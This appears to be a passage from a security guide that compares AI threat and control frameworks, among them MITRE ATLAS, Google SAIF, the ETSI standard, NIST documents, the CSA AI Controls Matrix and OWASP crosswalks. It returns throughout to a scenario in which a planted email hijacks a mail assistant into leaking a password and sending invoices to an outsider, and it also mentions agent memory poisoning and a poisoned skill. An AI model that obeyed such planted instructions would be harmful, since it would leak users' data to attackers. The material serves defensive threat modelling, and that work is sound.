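MITRE also claims to have discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw. "Unique" is hard to take literally, because its table of the techniques it describes this way includes several that were already in ATLAS, such as poisoning an agent's memory. Other agents share the underlying weaknesses if they store web pages and their owner's commands in the same memory without recording where each came from.

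### ATLAS and ATT&CK

According to MITRE (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS at launch came from ATT&CK. The two that ATLAS added concern the model itself. AI model access covers gaining some way to query or examine the model, and AI attack staging covers preparing an attack on it, for example by building a stand-in model to practise on. ATLAS also includes ordinary techniques, such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts, where they occur in attacks on AI.

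ATT&CK covers ordinary attack techniques in far more depth than ATLAS does. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK for business computer systems, about four times the ATLAS total. It also lists 703 detection strategies, which help analysts spot techniques in use, and 178 attacker groups. EC-Council's description of ATLAS includes no equivalent of the detection strategies or the attacker groups.

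Most attacks on an AI product involve both kinds of step. Suppose the planted email makes the mail assistant reveal a password that an employee once sent to a colleague. The attacker uses it to log in to the mail server, sets up a forwarding rule and moves on to the finance system. ATLAS describes how the attacker got the password. An analyst who used only ATT&CK would see a valid login with no explanation for it. ATLAS gives little help with following the attacker after the login, when the evidence is in the logs of the mail server and the finance system. ATT&CK has better guidance on what to look for there.

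Combining ATLAS with ATT&CK has become slightly harder this year. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) covers a change that split ATT&CK's defence evasion tactic in two, but the ATLAS data from May still had a single tactic of that name. A team that labels its findings with both matrices has to decide, case by case, which of the two ATT&CK tactics an ATLAS entry belongs to.

### What ATLAS omits

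ATLAS records documented attacks, which can include techniques that have worked only in research, graded "feasible". The OpenClaw investigation shows that MITRE can respond within weeks, but researchers could examine OpenClaw because it is open source and widely used. Outsiders are unlikely to examine the company's in-house mail assistant, and attacks on such systems may go unreported in ATLAS, as they may in OWASP's incident record. A technique missing from the matrix may therefore be impossible, untried or unreported.

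The ATLAS matrix gives no likelihoods. In the OpenClaw report, MITRE suggests using a technique's maturity grade as a proxy for real-world likelihood. The proxy is crude, since a technique that one attacker used once gets the same grade as one that attackers use every day. The grade also doesn't reflect the system under review. Exfiltration through an agent's tool is graded as realized, but it can't happen to an assistant that has no tool that can send data out. Grades can also vary between documents. The OpenClaw report seems to grade prompt injection as demonstrated, while PromptRiskDB's copy of MITRE's record grades it as realized, perhaps because MITRE updated the record or because the report used a narrower scope.

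PromptRiskDB also displays a "priority score", which appears to be the site's own addition. It gives 118 to prompt injection as a whole and 141 to the direct variant alone. These scores make little sense as a measure of danger, because the whole includes the variant.

The number of techniques in an attack is also a poor guide to its seriousness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used ATT&CK to map the methods of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reported that the least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The stage of the attack at which they used AI was often more informative. These people were using AI to attack other systems, so the finding applies to attacks on AI only by analogy, but it is a reason to be wary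 of ranking attack paths by length.

ATLAS also lacks a procedure for assessing a system, so teams have to build their own tests of whether a mitigation works in a particular product. Adam Wilson's *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), a SANS Institute paper, proposes a way to test one mitigation, the written guidelines a developer gives a model, by running automated prompt injection tests during development. MITRE has begun to fill the gap with scripts that imitate attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. In May, Cunningham and Dotter said the code was planned for public release.

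Like the OWASP lists, the ATLAS matrix lacks a diagram of the system. OpenClaw's draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* combines ATLAS with data-flow diagrams and a list of the components in scope.

Many entries in the matrix concern people who train or host models, and the mail assistant's team can skip most of those. *MITRE ATLAS*, an undated page on a personal website, argues that the matrix focuses too heavily on older attacks on machine learning, such as corrupting training data, to suit companies that only build on a rented model. That objection is weaker now that the matrix includes entries for agents, which apply whoever runs the model. The team can mark the entries that don't apply in MITRE's navigator, a web application for annotating the matrix. It should also record why they don't apply, because a reason such as "we don't train the model" stops being true if the company later starts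 to.

Cisco made a broader criticism in December 2025, arguing that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of a field that also includes harmful output, supply chains and misuse of agents. Cisco was introducing a rival taxonomy, so it had an interest in finding the others incomplete. MITRE had addressed some of the criticism about agents before Cisco published it, and addressed more in its 2026 releases. The OpenClaw investigation also gave ATLAS a case of a supply chain attack on an agent, carried out through a poisoned skill.

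The point about harmful output still holds when no attacker is involved. If the mail assistant puts a wrong bank account number in an invoice summary, there is no adversary and so no tactic to record. Some ATLAS mitigations still help in such cases. ATLAS lists a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools and recommends human approval as one defence. The same approval step would catch an assistant that misunderstood "clear out the old invoices", although nobody would find that case by looking for attackers.

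*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the matrix for supporting threat modelling because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". A team can tick off ATLAS entries just as thoughtlessly, especially the mitigations. "Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions" is a sensible control for the mail assistant, but an architect still has to decide which messages need approval, who approves them, what the approver sees, and how the software blocks a message until it is approved.

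## Design frameworks and control catalogues: what they contribute and omit

An architect implementing "human approval" in software can start with a design framework for the principles, then look in a control catalogue for individual measures.

### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google published its Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, in June 2023. In paraphrase, its six core elements are:

1. Extend the organisation's existing security foundations to its AI systems.
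2. Extend detection and response to attacks on AI.
3. Automate defences so that they keep pace with attackers.
4. Apply consistent controls across all the platforms the organisation uses.
5. Adjust controls as tests and incidents show what works.
6. Assess the risks of an AI system within the business process that uses it.

These six amount to a strategy for a security department. The sixth would lead the mail assistant's team to consider the invoices, because it requires them to ask what the inbox is for, but none of the six specifies what an engineer should build.

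Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The map has to cover more than code because a model's behaviour, unlike that of ordinary software, also depends on the data and training behind it. It lists 15 risks, each with matching controls (Google, 2025).

For each risk, the map shows separately where a weakness introduces it, where an attack exposes it, and where a control can mitigate it, since these places can differ. In the invoice theft, the hidden instruction enters with the mail and takes effect in the model, but the best place to stop the damage is the tool that sends messages.

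### One risk, from component to responsible party

Model exfiltration is the theft of a model's code or its weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model. The table traces this risk through Google's *SAIF Risk Map* and the accompanying lists of risks and controls.

| Question | Answer for model exfiltration |
| --- | --- |
| Which component? | The infrastructure that stores and serves the model |
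| What introduces the risk? | Inadequate security in either place |
| What exposes it? | Attackers who target vulnerabilities there |
| Which controls apply? | An inventory of models and data, access control over them, and secure-by-default machine-learning tooling |
| Who can implement the tooling control? | Model creators, and model consumers if they store models |

A model creator trains models, and a model consumer builds products on them. The mail assistant's company is a consumer that stores no model, so it can set this risk aside and ask its vendor about it. A company that does store models can also use the list of controls to see which other risks a control addresses. Google links secure-by-default tooling to three more risks (data poisoning, tampering with a model's source and tampering with its deployment), which helps a team justify the cost of the control.

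The chain ends before the engineering starts. An instruction to use secure-by-default libraries and hardware doesn't say which ones, or how to configure them.

The controls also poorly fit Google's example of the risk, the online leak of Meta's Llama model, which bypassed Meta's review of who could accept the licence. Meta was giving the weights to approved researchers at the time, and the leak probably came from someone who already had a legitimate copy. Better security on Meta's servers would not have stopped that person. An architect who read only the controls could miss the need to decide who receives a copy.

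### Agents, and the handover to the coalition

The second version of the framework, SAIF 2.0, adds risks and controls for agents. *Google SAIF*, an overview page, lists three principles for agents: human control, limited powers and observability. For the mail assistant, human control would mean that an identifiable employee is responsible for each message sent to an outside address. Limited powers would rule out a connector that can delete mail. Observability would require a log of the emails the assistant read before drafting each message, so that an analyst could trace a strange draft to the planted text.

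Google no longer maintains the risk map alone. CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced on 16 September that Google had given the coalition the map's data and that the coalition had committed to keeping it up to date. The resulting CoSAI Risk Map has separate files for components, risks, controls and personas (the roles that people and organisations play). The files are machine-readable, so a team can load them into its own review tool or automated checks.

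The coalition's records contain more than the chain in the table. For example, the record for adversarial training and testing assigns the control to model providers and application developers, and places it in training, evaluation and live operation. Another control, isolating an agent's credentials, would have helped the OpenClaw owners whose control panels displayed their keys. Omar Santos, co-chair of the coalition's governing board, describes a four-phase method for using the map that starts with the risks for each persona and ends with checks built into software development.

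Google's site still carries its own version, so a team that cites the map should name the publisher.

### Duties by stage: the UK code and the ETSI standard

SAIF arranges its advice by part of the system, while the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (January 2025) arranges it by stage of the system's life. ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and then a full European standard, EN 304 223. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also draws on the British and American cyber security agencies' guidelines on secure AI development.

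ETSI (2026) announced the final standard on 14 January, and national standards bodies have started to adopt it. Like most standards, it is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. It does not cover systems that academics build only for research and will not deploy.

UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports that the 2025 specification has 13 principles and 72 more detailed, trackable ones across five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The specification is 15 pages long. End of life is easy to forget. When the company retires the mail assistant, somebody has to delete the stored copies of messages and cancel the assistant's login, or an attacker may find both years later.

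One of the design principles is to "enable human responsibility" for AI systems. Under one of its provisions, organisations that rely on human oversight to control a risk must design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective.

An approval button on the mail assistant would not be enough to meet this. The designer has to do at least four things:

- Make the server hold every message to an outside address, so that the assistant cannot get round the approval screen.
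- Show the employee the full address, the attachments and the email that led to the draft.
- Plant bad drafts among good ones and count how many employees approve.
- Repeat the count when the screen changes or the assistant gains a tool.

The third step detects employees approving every draft unread, a failure that the OWASP verification requirement for approvals would miss. But the provision sets no pass mark. If employees stop 18 of 20 planted drafts, the oversight has clearly reduced the risk, and the company still has to decide whether losing two batches of invoices in twenty is acceptable.

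The standard also makes it harder to leave a duty without an owner, because its provisions name the parties they apply to, such as developers, system operators and data custodians. A small company can fill all three roles, in which case the labels help only if it assigns a named person to each.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*, 2023) is about how an organisation runs its work on AI. One of its four functions, Govern, applies throughout the organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage.

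| Function | What it involves | For the mail assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Policies, roles and accountability | Decide who may accept residual risk |
| Map | The system's context and its risks | Record that outsiders' text reaches the model |
| Measure | Testing and tracking those risks | Count how often planted instructions produce a draft |
| Manage | Priorities, treatment and follow-up | Fund the approval step and set a date to review it |

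Two companies could carry out all four functions conscientiously and build different assistants. One might require approval for every outside message, and the other might restrict the assistant to a list of known customers. The framework gives no reason to prefer either design, and NIST did not intend it to. NIST wrote it for voluntary use by organisations of every size and sector, independent of any particular application. It can therefore include general advice, such as treating the largest risks first, but not advice that depends on the details of a company's systems, such as the location of its mail server.

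The framework also covers more than security, since "secure and resilient" is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, along with others such as validity, safety, privacy and fairness. That breadth is useful for cases with no attacker, such as the wrong bank account number in an invoice summary. This is a failure of validity, and a team working through "measure" ought to test for it. For cyber security itself, the framework refers readers to other NIST publications, as *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* notes (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

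NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists two additions for particular settings, a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure.

### NIST's control overlays

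NIST's catalogue of actual controls is a much older publication, SP 800-53. It lists the US government's security and privacy controls, and has more than a thousand entries, counting the enhancements that strengthen basic controls. Nobody implements them all, so an organisation rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, starts from the baseline set of controls for that level, and adjusts it. An overlay is a published set of further selections and adjustments for a particular kind of system.

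NIST is writing overlays for AI and has outlined its method (NIST, 2026). It matches attacks in its taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, notes which controls a moderate-impact system should already have, and tailors the rest to the specific use. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. Its two examples are predicting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants.

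NIST's draft overlay covers 11 controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. None of the entries changes what the control requires. They all explain how the control applies to AI, and the entry for vulnerability scanning also fills in the scanning frequency, which the catalogue leaves to the organisation. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment. If the final overlays are similar, an organisation with a sound security programme will mostly need to reinterpret controls it already has.

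The outline then lists 48 more candidate controls, and NIST warns that the list is incomplete. One of them, automatic voltage control for power equipment, makes sense for a company with its own computing hardware but not for a team that calls a vendor's model. Threat modelling is one of the outline's 11 worked examples, so a catalogue can require a team to model threats, but the team still has to identify those threats itself.

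Some of the text would not apply to language models. The entry on detecting unauthorised commands suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for commands injected into a database query. This is reasonable for a stream of sensor readings, but in the mail assistant the malicious instruction is an ordinary English sentence, and a legitimate customer email may contain a very similar one.

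NIST plans one overlay for assistants and another for agents, but the agent overlay is the last of five in the planned order of release. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but the January outline moved the target to between April and June 2026. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page still offered only the outline and an earlier concept paper. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

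The page's title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays were called COSAiS until then, so finding them means searching under both names. The outline cites attack identifiers from the 2025 edition of the taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft of the next edition, came out on 9 November under a new publication number, and NIST will have to check the outline's references against it before finalising the overlays.

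### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's other project in this area, the Cyber AI Profile, is broader. It indicates which outcomes in the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as protecting data or recovering from an incident, deserve priority where AI is involved.

The draft has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first covers the mail assistant's own weaknesses. The third might matter to the company because criminals can use language models to write more convincing phishing emails, but the remedy is mostly outside the assistant.

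A security director could use the profile to decide what to fund, and an architect could use an overlay to decide what to specify. The profile is no closer to completion than the overlays. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until the end of January and held working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the new name, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". A company can borrow ideas from either project now, but it shouldn't tell a customer that it complies with either.

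### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, already has a complete control catalogue for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (June 2026). A control objective states what a measure should achieve and leaves some freedom in how to achieve it.

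Many of the domains would be familiar to any auditor of cloud services. Examples in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* include identity and access management, and the privacy and security of data throughout its life. Model security is specific to AI. The matrix labels its controls by type and separates those for risks unique to AI from those for risks AI shares with cloud computing, so a company that has already passed a cloud audit can start with the controls that are new to it.

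The AI Controls Matrix's supporting material may be worth more to a team than its list of controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) gives guidance on implementing and assessing each of the 243 controls in the first version, with recommendations by role. The alliance also derives questionnaires for vendors from the matrix. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, emphasises the new version's expanded coverage and its mappings to other documents.

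The matrix is difficult to use because of its size. At 20 minutes per control, a first reading against one system takes one person about 82 hours, or two working weeks. A bank may find this normal, but a team of four with one assistant will probably skim the matrix and may miss controls that its system needs.

### From least privilege to a test

Turning a principle such as least privilege into something a reviewer can check takes a lot of work. SAIF applies this principle to agents as limited powers, and the NIST catalogue lists it as control AC-06. The predictive AI outline says the organisation should identify and authorise the minimum access rights that users, services, models and pipelines need for their functions. It also extends the control to non-human identities, including agents, and suggests giving separate components their own logins instead of a shared one.

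| Level | Wording for the mail assistant | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | An agent has only the permissions its job requires | Design framework |
| Control | Identify and authorise the minimum access rights for each person and each piece of software | Control catalogue |
| Requirement | The assistant has its own login, which can read one mailbox and submit messages to the approval step, and nothing else | Architect |
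| Test | Using that login, try to open a colleague's mailbox, delete a message and create a forwarding rule; the mail server must refuse all three | Tester |
| Evidence | The server's record of the refusals and a list of the login's permissions, renewed after each change to the connector | Mail administrator |

The published documents supply the first two rows. The company has to write the other three, and the third contains the important judgement. If the architect had decided that the assistant needed to delete mail, the tester would have left deletion out of the test, and the assistant would have passed with a dangerous permission. A pass therefore shows only that the system meets the requirement. Someone other than the tester, preferably not the person who wrote the requirement, has to check whether it is tight enough.

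Least privilege would limit the invoice theft to one employee's mailbox but would not prevent it, because the attacker only needs to read that mailbox and send mail, and the assistant must have permission to do both.

### Missing attacks, and the case for breadth

Neither the principle nor control AC-06 describes an attack, so an architect could study both without noticing that two harmless permissions become dangerous together when an outsider can write to the inbox. To see this, the team needs the sequence of steps from an adversary matrix, or a colleague who looks for ways to abuse the system.

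Catalogues also give little help in deciding which controls matter most for a single system. A baseline narrows the choice by impact level and an overlay narrows it by type of AI, but both are written for a whole class of systems. If the company met 246 of the 247 objectives in the AI Controls Matrix, its compliance rate would be 99.6 percent, but it would still lose the invoices if the missing objective was the one that would have kept the message from leaving.

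Auditors can reasonably argue that they need breadth and stability more than detail about the latest attack. An audit compares a system with the same criteria year after year, which is impossible if the criteria change monthly. The number of techniques in ATLAS grew by more than half between September 2025 and May 2026, while the AI Controls Matrix went from 243 controls to 247 between its first version and version 1.1. The matrix changes slowly enough for a company to base a policy or staff training on it.

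Designers choose permissions and boundaries before anyone has attacked the system, and a good control works against more than recorded attacks. For example, removing the assistant's permission to delete mail protects against planted instructions, ambiguous requests and attack methods that nobody has thought of yet.

The argument is convincing for controls of that general kind. It is weaker where the technology has changed what a control must do, because slow publication then leaves a gap, as with the unpublished agent overlay. Breadth also doesn't determine the order of work. The mail assistant's team will build the approval step in the first week if it starts from the invoice theft, but may not reach it until the second week if it goes through the 247 objectives in printed order.

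## Linking entries across frameworks

A team that starts from the invoice theft still has to show an auditor which objectives in the AI Controls Matrix its approval step meets. It can look for them in a crosswalk, a table that links entries of one framework to entries of another. The team can also start from a control and use the same table to find attacks it might counter.

The simplest crosswalks only pair identifiers. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, give the example of a standard whose identity governance control is linked to the account management control, AC-2, in NIST's catalogue. The link doesn't show whether the two controls are equivalent, overlap, or if one is a prerequisite for the other. Readers have to open both documents to find out, so the crosswalk only saves them time finding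 the right page.

### How two entries can be related

The guide by Scarfone and colleagues sets out NIST's method for recording what kind of link it is. These are the main relations, with examples from the mail assistant where possible:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Both entries cover the same thing, perhaps in different words | Two rules on managing credentials, one for "users" and one for "individuals" |
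| Subset | The second entry covers everything in the first, and more | SAIF's limited powers (agents only) and NIST's least privilege (people and software) |
| Intersects | The entries overlap, and each has content the other lacks | Excessive agency, and identity and privilege abuse, on the two OWASP lists |
| Supports | The first entry helps achieve the second, in whole or in part | An approval step, and ETSI's principle of human responsibility |
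| No relationship | The entries have nothing in common | Voltage control, and misinformation |

The relation between two entries can depend on how the author compares them. The first row is based on two real NIST entries. They only intersect when compared word for word, because each contains a word that the other lacks, but they are equal when compared by meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people. Authors can also compare the results of carrying out each entry. NIST asks them to state which comparison they made.

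"Supports" has three optional refinements. The first entry can be one example of how to achieve the second, a necessary part of it, or a prerequisite for it. An approval step is one example of how to make people responsible for the assistant's messages, since a company could do this in other ways. A list of the assistant's permissions is a prerequisite for trimming them.

Other authors use these words more loosely. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, jinnu92's personal guide to 30 entries from three OWASP lists, treats two entries as overlapping when the same underlying vulnerability appears in different settings. This helps readers find related advice, but a reviewer can't tell from it how much of one entry the other covers.

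### Building a crosswalk

Under NIST's method, the author first writes down who will use the crosswalk, why they need it, what types of entry it links, in which direction, and how complete it will be. One sentence can cover most of this, for example "Reviewers of AI assistants need to know which NIST controls reduce the risks on the OWASP list."

Scarfone and colleagues' guide recommends recording only the strongest direct links in most cases, because a table with every weak connection would be too crowded to be useful. The table's author then maps a representative sample and asks other experts to review it, which reduces individual bias and exposes problems before most of the work is done. Each link should come with a reason. The guide also suggests examining the pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals links that the author missed.

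### From prompt injection to a control

The table traces prompt injection from the OWASP list to a control in NIST's catalogue. The relations between the entries are interpretations made for this example.

| From | To | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP LLM01:2026, prompt injection | ATLAS AML.T0051, prompt injection | Superset: OWASP covers any input with this effect, ATLAS only malicious prompts |
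| ATLAS AML.T0051 | ATLAS mitigation: limit an agent's tools while it handles untrusted data | The mitigation reduces the technique |
| The same mitigation | NIST AC-06, least privilege | Supports, as one example of how to achieve it |

For the mail assistant, an architect could turn the mitigation into a requirement that the assistant can save drafts but not send mail while a message from outside is in the prompt.

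The middle link matters most for security, but none of NIST's standard relations describes it. "Supports" means that one entry helps achieve another, so it does not fit a prompt injection, which the company wants to prevent. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind, giving the example of someone who studies a technology's risks and wants to map its components to threats and countermeasures. They allow custom relations but ask authors to contact NIST first.

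A useful custom relation would show whether a control prevents an attack, limits the damage or only detects the attack. A reader of the ATLAS mitigations would then see immediately that telemetry logging only detects a prompt injection.

### OWASP's two mappings

OWASP publishes mappings in the 2026 LLM list and in a separate crosswalk. The list links its ten risks to other frameworks, including NIST's publications, ATLAS, the agentic Top 10 and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE is MITRE's catalogue of underlying flaws in software, and many code scanners label their findings with CWE numbers.

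*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), an independent attempt to link the 2025 list to CWE, shows how uneven the fit can be. It links prompt injection to five weaknesses, four of them familiar from ordinary web security and one written for language models. It links misinformation to none, because misinformation comes from the way a model generates text rather than from a flaw in the code. A company that files all its security work under CWE numbers would therefore have no category for an error such as a wrong bank account number in an invoice summary.

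For excessive agency, the table lists missing authorisation and missing authentication. Neither quite fits a mail connector that the company deliberately authorised to delete messages, although the assistant did not need that permission.

The separate crosswalk, from September 2026, is much larger. It covers 25 frameworks, including laws and management standards as well as security documents. OWASP suggests using it to find controls for a given risk and to look for gaps. OWASP has also published a two-way mapping between its agentic list and AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents.

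In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, Guilherme Junior describes an earlier version of the large crosswalk, which he created and leads. That version had 41 entries: ten from the 2025 LLM list, ten from the agentic list and 21 on data security. Each of its 67 mapping files showed which controls in one framework address each risk on one list. "Address" can mean preventing an attack, detecting it or only helping a little.

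Even the stated number of frameworks in that version varies. The package description gives 17, the main text gives 20, and the table of source lists gives 23 for two of the three lists. The LLM list has 23 rather than 20 because of three extra files, which cover a threat classification scheme, a catalogue of software weaknesses and a testing guide. The 17 may be left over from an older release.

A large crosswalk also takes a long time to review. If the September crosswalk links every entry to every framework, it has 51 × 25 = 1,275 combinations, many with several controls. At ten minutes per combination, one expert would need more than five working weeks to check them.

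Many organisations now use language models to draft such mappings. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that a model can produce a complete mapping in minutes, with a plausible reason for every link, but that no authoritative answer exists to check it against. Someone who inspects only the output may also be unable to see an error. A company can treat each link as unreviewed until a named person has read both entries and signed it. It needs to do this only for the links it relies on, which for the mail assistant might be thirty.

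### Links that do not chain

A common shortcut is to combine two crosswalks. If a risk links to a technique, and the technique links to a control, it's tempting to conclude that the control reduces the risk. With set relations, the conclusion follows in some cases and not in others:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
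| Superset | Subset | They share at least B |
| Subset | Superset | Nothing |
| Intersects | Intersects | Nothing |

Even in the first three rows, two links can be joined safely only if both are based on the same kind of comparison. Two entries with similar wording may lead to different results, so a link based on wording can't be joined to one based on results.

The fourth row misleads people because both links look strong. Two entries can fall under the same broad entry and have nothing else in common. Similarly, in the CWE mapping, Singh and colleagues link both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage to CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information, but passing a test for system prompt leakage does not show that the assistant keeps invoices private.

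"Supports" links are harder to chain because the term also covers partial help. Scarfone and colleagues warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

Meeting AC-06 doesn't show that prompt injection has been treated, even though links connect the two. Suppose the company satisfies AC-06 by giving the assistant a login that opens only one mailbox, and never builds the tool limit. This is a legitimate way to apply least privilege, because the tool limit is only one example of how to achieve AC-06. A reviewer who followed the links backwards from AC-06 would mark prompt injection as treated, but the hidden text could still cause the assistant to send ten invoices to an outsider.

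The remedy is to check directly whether the control, as the company built it, reduces the risk on this assistant. A reviewer would do this by sending the assistant a planted email.

### Counts that mislead

Tools often turn a crosswalk into a coverage score, usually some version of this:

coverage = entries linked to at least one control in place ÷ all entries

Suppose the mail assistant's company logs everything the model reads and writes, and an author with a loose standard for links has linked logging to all ten OWASP risks. The score is 10 ÷ 10, or 100 percent, even though the company hasn't prevented anything yet. If it then adds its best control, the approval step, which would stop most invoice thefts, the score stays at 100 percent, so the score can't help the company decide what to build.

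The choice of denominator changes the score too. A commercial tool from The Art of Service compares the 2025 LLM list with OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications. Its page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs OWASP Top 10:2025* gives 62 percent coverage, and *OWASP Top 10:2025 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* gives 50 percent. Both pages count five direct links. The first figure seems to be five out of eight and the second five out of ten, although the LLM list also has ten entries. The first page also reports zero gaps in its header and three in its text. Both lists consist of risks, so neither percentage measures protection.

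Guilherme Junior offers a web application that scores an organisation's coverage in 60 seconds. The user selects the frameworks the organisation implements, and the application shows the gaps. Users can also upload results from testing tools to validate the score. This is worth the extra time, because otherwise the score depends only on which frameworks the user selected.

Missing links are often more informative than a high score. The Secure Controls Framework, a large control catalogue, uses NIST's set relations to compare its controls with NIST's profile for generative AI. One row, which lists factors such as psychological effects on people and the possibility of malicious use, is marked "no relationship" because the catalogue had no applicable control. A company that relies on the catalogue can see that it needs another source for that row.

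FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial services, also acknowledges the limits of a mapping from its AI controls to a set of detection rules. It calls the mapping "one-way and lossy" and explains that the rules are adjacent to a control's purpose, not equivalent to it. Readers could still miscount such links despite this warning.

### Numbers that change meaning

OWASP numbers its LLM risks by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. The first column of risks below comes from a table of security measures by RAND, an American research institute, and uses numbers from before the 2025 edition.

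| Number | Older edition | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM05 | Supply chain | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

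Only the risks listed as LLM01 and LLM02 kept the same numbers between the 2025 and 2026 lists. An outdated reference is easy to miss because its number still exists in the new list. For example, if a company used the 2025 list to label a test "LLM07", the test tries to extract the assistant's standing instructions, but a reviewer using the 2026 list will take it as a test for misinformation.

One row of RAND's table shows why a reference to an entry needs a year or title as well as a number. The row recommends restricting a model's access to networks and internal services. It gives the year for two entries from an OWASP list for programming interfaces, as in "API6:2023", but not for LLM07 and LLM08. It also prints the titles. Without them, a reader in 2026 would think from the number that network restrictions were a defence against misinformation.

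Updating old records includes changing LLM07 to LLM08, LLM08 to LLM09, and LLM09 to LLM07. Someone who makes those replacements in that order across a whole spreadsheet will label all three risks LLM07. It's safer to add the year to every old label first, then convert each one once.

Some entries also changed in scope. For example, "system prompt leakage" became the broader "hidden context exposure". In NIST's terms, the old entry is probably a subset of the new one, so the company has to extend its test as well as relabel it. Guilherme Junior's earlier version of the crosswalk used the 2025 list, so anyone who downloaded it should check the edition before citing an entry number.

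### Alternatives to crosswalks

Some authors would avoid much of this work by putting everything in one framework. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single taxonomy for attacks on AI systems and for harmful content. They describe it as a shared language that covers the whole life of a system, several agents working together, and images and sound as well as text. It has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content.

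Cisco compared its taxonomy with existing frameworks on seven dimensions that it chose. It gave its own taxonomy a "yes" on all seven, and gave ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists one "yes" each. One of the dimensions, "unified integration", favours a framework designed to be unified.

Anyone building a single taxonomy also has to decide where each attack belongs. Cisco places every technique under one objective, so direct prompt injection comes under goal hijacking, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several objectives. In the invoice theft, the attacker hijacks the assistant's goal to steal data, and an analyst who looked only under data theft could miss the injection. NIST's taxonomy lists such attacks more than once, which avoids this problem but inflates the counts.

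The larger obstacle is that auditors, customers and regulators already refer to other frameworks. Adopting Cisco's taxonomy will give a company's security team a more consistent vocabulary, but the company will need to map it to those other frameworks.

The AI Defense Matrix, by Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, organises security work by what a company has to protect. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* describes it as one grid for assigning ownership, finding gaps and selecting controls. Its eight rows are classes of AI asset, such as models, training data and agent identities. Its six columns are the functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A security team checks what process or technology it has for each of the 48 cells.

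An asset class gets its own row only if it needs defences beyond ordinary security, and assets that the same team defends with the same category of tools share a row. This keeps the grid short. The mail assistant's team could set aside the rows for training data and AI-generated code, and concentrate on the text the assistant reads, its login and the traffic to its tools.

The grid helps expose neglected functions. Many teams would find something to write under "protect" and nothing under "recover", although somebody has to decide what to do after the invoices are stolen. But a filled cell shows only that a measure exists, much like a link in a crosswalk. The invoice theft also spans several rows, and the grid can't show their order. Zeltser offers cross-mappings to other frameworks alongside the grid, so it doesn't replace crosswalks.

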